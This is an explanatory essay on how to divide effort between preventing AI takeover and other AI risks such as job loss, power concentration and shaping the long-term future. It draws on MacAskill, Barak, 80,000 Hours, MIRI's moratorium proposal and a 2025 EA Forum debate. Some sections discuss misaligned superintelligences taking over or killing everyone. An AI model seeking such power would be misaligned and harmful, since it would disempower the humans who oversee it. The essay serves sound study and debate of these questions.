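MacAskill said at the symposium that interest in making a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future, even if it kills everyone, "is tiny". For comparison, he noted that US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to cut by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the discussion, objected that agencies use the figure for much smaller decisions, so multiplying it this way isn't very meaningful. MacAskill's more basic point still holds, because people have an obvious reason to pay for their own survival and hardly any to pay for a better future after their deaths.

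A neglected problem can be a good one to work on, since the first few researchers may find easy improvements. MacAskill remembers when work on preventing takeover seemed hopelessly speculative, and says he was wrong to be so sceptical about it. That work now benefits from experiments on real models, but research on what AI will do after taking over is much harder to test. A large programme would therefore be premature, though a few researchers could be worth funding.

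### A misaligned superintelligence might not win

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disputes an earlier step in the mootness claim. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he argues that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence if aligned ones are much more powerful. He compares the misaligned one to North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its modern weapons. Today it is poor and isolated because its neighbours and rivals have modern weapons too. Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed.

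A commenter replies that AI might produce a century's worth of new technology in five years, and that the defenders would have to counter every dangerous invention in time. If there were ten such inventions and the defenders had an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each, they would have about a 60 percent chance of stopping all ten. Barak answers that he isn't promising safety, and that the aligned AIs would need an advantage like the one the United States has over North Korea, not the one it has over Russia.

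Another commenter doubts that the defenders would be aligned. Copies of one model would share its flaws, so if one were misaligned, a million others probably would be too. Models from different companies might have different flaws, but companies often use similar methods.

Barak is optimistic about a world where most powerful AIs are aligned and a few aren't. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about partial alignment concerns a single AI with some of the right values, so the two views don't directly contradict each other. Barak's argument is mainly a reason to think takeover is less likely. If he is right, people could still have to deal with unemployment, dictators and other AI risks even if a misaligned superintelligence existed.

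### What this means for jobs and power

Most ordinary preparation would still lose its value after a takeover. Wage insurance can't help people whose living conditions depend entirely on an AI, and a law against coups can't restrain a system that has already replaced the government. Even if a future after takeover would be worth 30 percent as much as one without it, these policies would do almost nothing to raise that figure.

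There are some exceptions. Stockpiles of protective suits could save lives if an AI released a pathogen in a failed attempt to take over, or even in a successful one that didn't aim to kill everyone. Preventing a coup could also have a small effect on what happens after takeover, because a dictator might train AI to be more ruthless than an elected government would.

The chance of survival also matters to someone who counts only people alive today. The earlier comparison assumed that takeover would kill everyone, and found that a jobs programme did about a third as much good as lowering the chance of takeover by a hundredth of a percentage point. If takeover would kill half of people on average, the programme does nearly two-thirds as much good, leaving aside what the survivors would lose. Greenblatt doesn't think differences in how many people would die should change most people's priorities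 much, because even if everyone survived, they would have lost control of the future, and that future would probably be much worse.

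## How should effort be divided in practice?

The biggest problem isn't always the best one to work on, because other people may already be doing most of what anyone can do about it. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explains that the usual approach is to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, since an extra person can do the most good there. The argument that takeover makes other risks moot is only about how big the problems are. Someone who accepts it still needs to know how many people work on each problem and how much difference one more would make.

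### Counting the people

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, an undated guide that uses figures from 2025, estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens for many other AI risks.

The first figure depends on definitions. People who campaign for a ban on superintelligence are trying to prevent takeover but don't do alignment or control research. Some university researchers do relevant work without calling it safety research, and some staff at safety organisations work on other things.

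Rose Hadshar wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to extreme power concentration in April 2025 and updated it that December. At that point, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working to stop anyone from using AI to concentrate power, and even fewer doing so full time. Many more people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work against concentrated power in general. Hadshar wrote in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that she believes the guide is one of the few overviews of how AI could be used to concentrate power.

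*The case for trying to make good futures better* gives the smallest estimate, saying that about ten people work specifically on making the future close to the best possible one if humanity survives. It adds that other work, such as campaigning for justice, often helps too.

There is no good estimate of the effort going into economic adjustment, because it's unclear where the field ends. Labour economists, tax officials and unemployment office staff all do work that would help people who lost their jobs to AI, though few of them work on AI specifically. The United States alone spends $1.7 trillion on welfare, according to 80,000 Hours.

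There is also no good figure for total spending on preventing AI takeover. AI companies pay for much of the research, and a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety research or product development.

### What neglect does to the value of extra work

The first people to work on a problem can usually choose the most promising projects. If each doubling of the number of workers produces the same amount of progress, an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. When a doubling is equally valuable in both fields, an extra person achieves about 33 times as much in a field of 30 as in a field of 1,000. If the larger field works on takeover and a doubling there is worth five times as much, an extra person still achieves more in the smaller field until it has about 200 people.

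Very small fields may not follow this pattern. A newcomer may find nobody to learn from and no project to join, or the field may be small because people tried it and gave up. Mistakes can also do more damage when a few people shape the whole field. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans against power concentration could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly. But it thinks working on the risk is probably the best option for people who are well placed to do so.

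Thousands of economists already study retraining, so one more would probably add little. But governments may be neglecting to plan for a permanent loss of wages. Unemployment insurance usually supports people for a limited time while they look for another job, which won't be enough if AI takes the other jobs too.

Participants in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of an online debate, disagreed about neglect in a similar way. One pointed out that almost every political movement is trying to improve the future, so the cause isn't neglected. Derek Shiller replied that most of these efforts assume the world will go on working as it has for the past 50 years. He thought far fewer people were considering how to get through a period when very capable AI is everywhere.

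How neglected a problem will be later also matters, especially to someone about to spend five years on a doctorate. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, expects more effort to go into preventing AI takeover because almost everyone wants to stay alive. He argues that the risk would remain high only if the people in charge of superintelligence were deluded about it or willing to gamble their lives for a bit more power. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about whether people thousands of years from now make a subtle moral mistake.

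Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people often fail to protect themselves when doing so requires looking ahead. For example, he said they spend more time and money on their local sports team than on research to slow ageing, even though ageing kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else. David Mathers, another commenter, noted that a cautious company can't stop a reckless one. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is some evidence for MacAskill's prediction, since warnings have clearly mobilised people inside the companies, but it doesn't show that they will act in time.

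### Does anyone know what would help?

MacAskill thinks more is at stake in flourishing than in survival, and that flourishing is more neglected, but he concedes in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that it is probably less tractable.

Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which people have an 80 percent chance of surviving, and the future would then be worth 10 percent of the ideal. Raising that 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating every risk of catastrophe. On these numbers, flourishing is a problem 36 times larger than survival, but low tractability could cancel this advantage. If work on flourishing were 10 times less tractable than work on survival, an extra unit of effort would still do 3.6 times as much good. If it were 100 times less tractable, the extra unit would do only about a third as much. These comparisons don't account for how neglected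 each kind of work is.

At Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill gave several reasons to explore the area anyway. He argued that problems generally differ less in tractability than in size or neglect, and that people can't be confident a problem is hopeless when they have barely tried to solve it. For instance, if there is a 10 percent chance that work on AI's legal rights is as tractable as alignment research, its expected tractability is at least a tenth as high.

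He also pointed out that the area includes many separate problems. If there were six, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being tractable, the chance that at least one was tractable would be 74 percent. But the chances may not be independent. If nobody can predict the effects of any policy more than 20 years ahead, several of the six could be intractable for the same reason.

MacAskill is most influenced by the fact that research on takeover once seemed hopeless and then became tractable. This is encouraging, but people are more likely to remember speculative fields that succeeded than ones that faded away. Factory farming is a more specific example of a problem that was tractable all along, but advocates had to find the right method. According to 80,000 Hours, the share of people who are vegetarian or vegan has hardly changed in 20 years of animal advocacy. But a ten-year, roughly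 $85 million campaign aimed at companies has kept around a billion chickens out of cages.

David Manheim (2025), in *…but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that nobody knows what would reliably improve the long-run future. People have some idea of what could cause extinction and how to avoid it, but if humanity survives, the future could go in countless ways. Most efforts to improve it could help in some of those futures and do harm in others. Suppose a project has a 55 percent chance of making the future one unit better and a 45 percent chance of making it one unit worse. Its expected value is only a tenth of a unit, and a small error in the probabilities could make it negative.

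In the comments, Nick Laing listed movements that deliberately improved the future, including the campaigns to abolish slavery, give women the vote and provide free HIV treatment. They mostly worked by changing laws and customs in their own time. Manheim largely agreed. These examples suggest that the objection is strongest against attempts to steer civilisation over thousands of years, and weaker against a law that stops a president from ordering an automated army to attack parliament, because that law would be useful as soon as such an army existed.

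Tyler John defended more ambitious attempts. He argued that if people can build powerful AI with stable, well-understood goals, they can predictably affect the distant future by choosing those goals. Manheim replied that this was an argument for alignment research. Both could be right, since alignment research would let people choose an AI's goals, but somebody would still have to choose them well.

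### The 2025 debate on priorities

These arguments were part of *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which ran from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. Participants marked on a sliding scale whether they thought it better, on the margin, to reduce "the chance of our extinction" or to increase "the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant that they were judging where the next talented person or funder with no prior preference should go. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI.

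That last definition made the vote a poor test of the takeover-first view. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, "we" would count as having survived. MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future, and he expected few people who understood the question to vote for reducing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, so he voted for improving the future. William Kiely thought the definition was so far from the ordinary meaning that he ignored it and voted fairly strongly for reducing extinction.

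*Best of*, the organisers' wrap-up, presents the final vote as an image without totals. The reasons that voters gave are more informative anyway.

Many who favoured reducing extinction risk argued that it was more tractable. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Others argued that humanity could fix other mistakes later, but not extinction. Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future in detail, because visions that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably seem bad today.

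People on the other side often doubted that survival would be good. Several feared that future societies would treat digital minds the way farms treat animals now, so helping civilisation survive could increase suffering. Some thought the extinction of all intelligent life, including AI, was so unlikely this century that there was little risk left to reduce. Another voter thought alignment was turning out to be easy and governance hard, so the main danger was that governments or companies would use obedient AI to lock in a dystopia.

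One concern is that improving the future might mean helping one group's values win at another's expense. A voter in the *Discussion Thread* noted that capturing 5 percent more of the universe for utilitarian aims would leave 5 percent less for everyone else's. John's deliberately cynical simplification at the symposium was that attempts to change the long-run future are power grabs by people with particular values. If that's right, the work may be neglected only until other people notice what they would lose.

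The forum user jackva thought the exercise was a mistake, because few projects clearly serve only one of the two goals. A voter gave the example of promoting democracy, which might serve both.

One of the few voters to suggest a division of effort compared alignment to an exam in which avoiding extinction is a pass and a flourishing future is an A. This voter guessed that 1 to 5 percent of current effort went to the extra questions needed for an A, such as how to prevent gradual disempowerment, and suggested that the share should be 5 to 20 percent. Another participant replied that those questions were part of the main test, and that getting them wrong would still kill everyone, just more slowly. If so, the case for working on them is even stronger.

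### Would a moratorium solve the other problems too?

MacAskill accepts that his case for flourishing doesn't work for someone who thinks takeover is very likely. But such a person may not want to fund more alignment research either. A participant in the *Discussion Thread* argued that no current technique comes close to 99.9 percent safety, and that surviving superintelligence for more than a few years would require something like thirteen nines of safety. Even if each dangerous decision by a superintelligence had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in disaster, people would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand of them.

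Greg Colbourn and MIRI therefore want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Suppose a moratorium would lower the chance of takeover from 90 to 10 percent. A campaign that made a moratorium one percentage point more likely would then lower the chance of takeover by 0.8 points. Someone who thinks a moratorium would lower the chance from 20 to 5 percent would expect the same campaign to lower it by only 0.15 points.

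Colbourn also argues, as he did against Moorhouse, that a moratorium would make the other work redundant. The delegation claim is that an aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems, but on Colbourn's argument a moratorium would make them go away without one.

How much a moratorium would solve depends on what governments restrict. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, but let people keep using current AI. It would therefore leave the risk of job losses and coups that need only fairly weak AI. Propagandists would still have persuasive chatbots, and terrorists would still have any existing model capable enough in biology to help them. Governments would still have to respond to each of these dangers, though they would have more time because AI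 progress would probably be slower.

A moratorium would also create problems. Inspectors would need to know where the world's advanced chips were and what people were using them for. A government with that power could use it against political opponents or quietly exempt its own military. Cheating would also become more rewarding, because a secret project could gain a lead of years rather than months over rivals who had stopped. If one country suspected another of running such a project, it might threaten to bomb the data centre.

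Ending the moratorium could be dangerous too. If chip-making continued and computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same money would buy 32 times as much computing after ten years. Developers could then make a sudden leap, leaving people less time to notice mistakes. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chip production as well or by relaxing the rules in stages. They would also have to agree on what counted as proof that superintelligence was safe, and companies waiting to build it would press them to accept weaker proof.

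If an aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 600 million of the 8 billion people alive today would die during a ten-year moratorium. If we generously assume that aligned superintelligence would have saved them all, and count only people alive now, then someone who thinks superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone should accept the delay if it lowers that chance to 89 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent should accept it only if it lowers the chance below about 13.5 percent.

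A moratorium may still be the right policy, and at Colbourn's odds the case for one is strong. But it would need treaty lawyers, inspectors, and limits on how governments could use the powers it gave them. People working on broad preparedness are trying to develop much of the same expertise.

### What the organisations prioritise

MIRI's priorities are now largely political, since its main aim is a worldwide halt.

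Forethought has chosen very different subjects. In August 2025, MacAskill listed areas he wanted people to make tractable through concerted effort: AI-enabled coups, AI for better reasoning and coordination, the character of advanced AI, its legal rights, the governance of projects to build superintelligence, and the governance of deep space. But he claims only that work on flourishing is in "the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival.

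80,000 Hours is somewhere in between. It calls AI takeover its top-rated problem, but its current list of core problems also includes extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, conflict between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change. Its "emerging priorities" overlap with Forethought's list and include the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, better decision-making with AI, and space governance. Neither list has an entry for unemployment.

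These differences partly reflect different estimates of the chance of takeover. They may also reflect a division of labour. Suppose Forethought believed that 80 percent of all effort on AI risk should go into preventing takeover. It could still reasonably spend all its own time on other problems if it thought that preventing takeover already received 95 percent. An organisation's priorities show where it thinks it can add most, which may be quite different from how it would divide the world's effort.

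### One person, one funder, one society

A single person can't noticeably change how neglected a field is, and usually does best by specialising. Their skills can matter more than which problem they choose. If a labour economist would be ten times as useful studying wages as studying neural networks, alignment research would have to be more than ten times as valuable to justify switching. The choice of project also matters a great deal. In the data on health treatments that 80,000 Hours uses, the best were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. The original analysis overstated the top result, but the best treatments were still far better than average after corrections. If AI projects vary nearly as much, an excellent project on power concentration could easily do more good than a mediocre one on takeover.

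A large funder changes how neglected a field is. Someone with $100 million for a field of 30 people would have more than $3 million per person and would soon run out of good projects to fund. The funder would then have to pay to train newcomers or give some of the money to other fields, as the allocation rule implies once returns in the first field fall.

Funders can also benefit from exploring. Suppose a funder spends 5 percent of its budget looking for better projects and has a one-in-five chance of finding some twice as good as its current best. If it spends the rest on the best projects it knows of after looking, it can expect to achieve about 14 percent more than it would without looking. For the same reason, even a funder that cares only about preventing takeover could explore unfamiliar ways to do so.

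A whole society has much more money and many more people to divide among risks. One percent of what the United States spends on welfare would pay for about 85,000 researchers at $200,000 a year each, 85 times the estimated number now working on alignment and control. Governments could greatly expand work on AI takeover while still helping the unemployed, provided they could find and train enough researchers.

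Political attention is harder to expand. A legislature might pass only one major AI law in a session, and leaders who use their influence to win a treaty halting superintelligence may have little left for one on autonomous weapons. If people worried about AI takeover and trade unions each insist that their bill comes first, neither may pass. So the argument for putting takeover first is stronger when deciding which law to pass first than when deciding how to spend public money.
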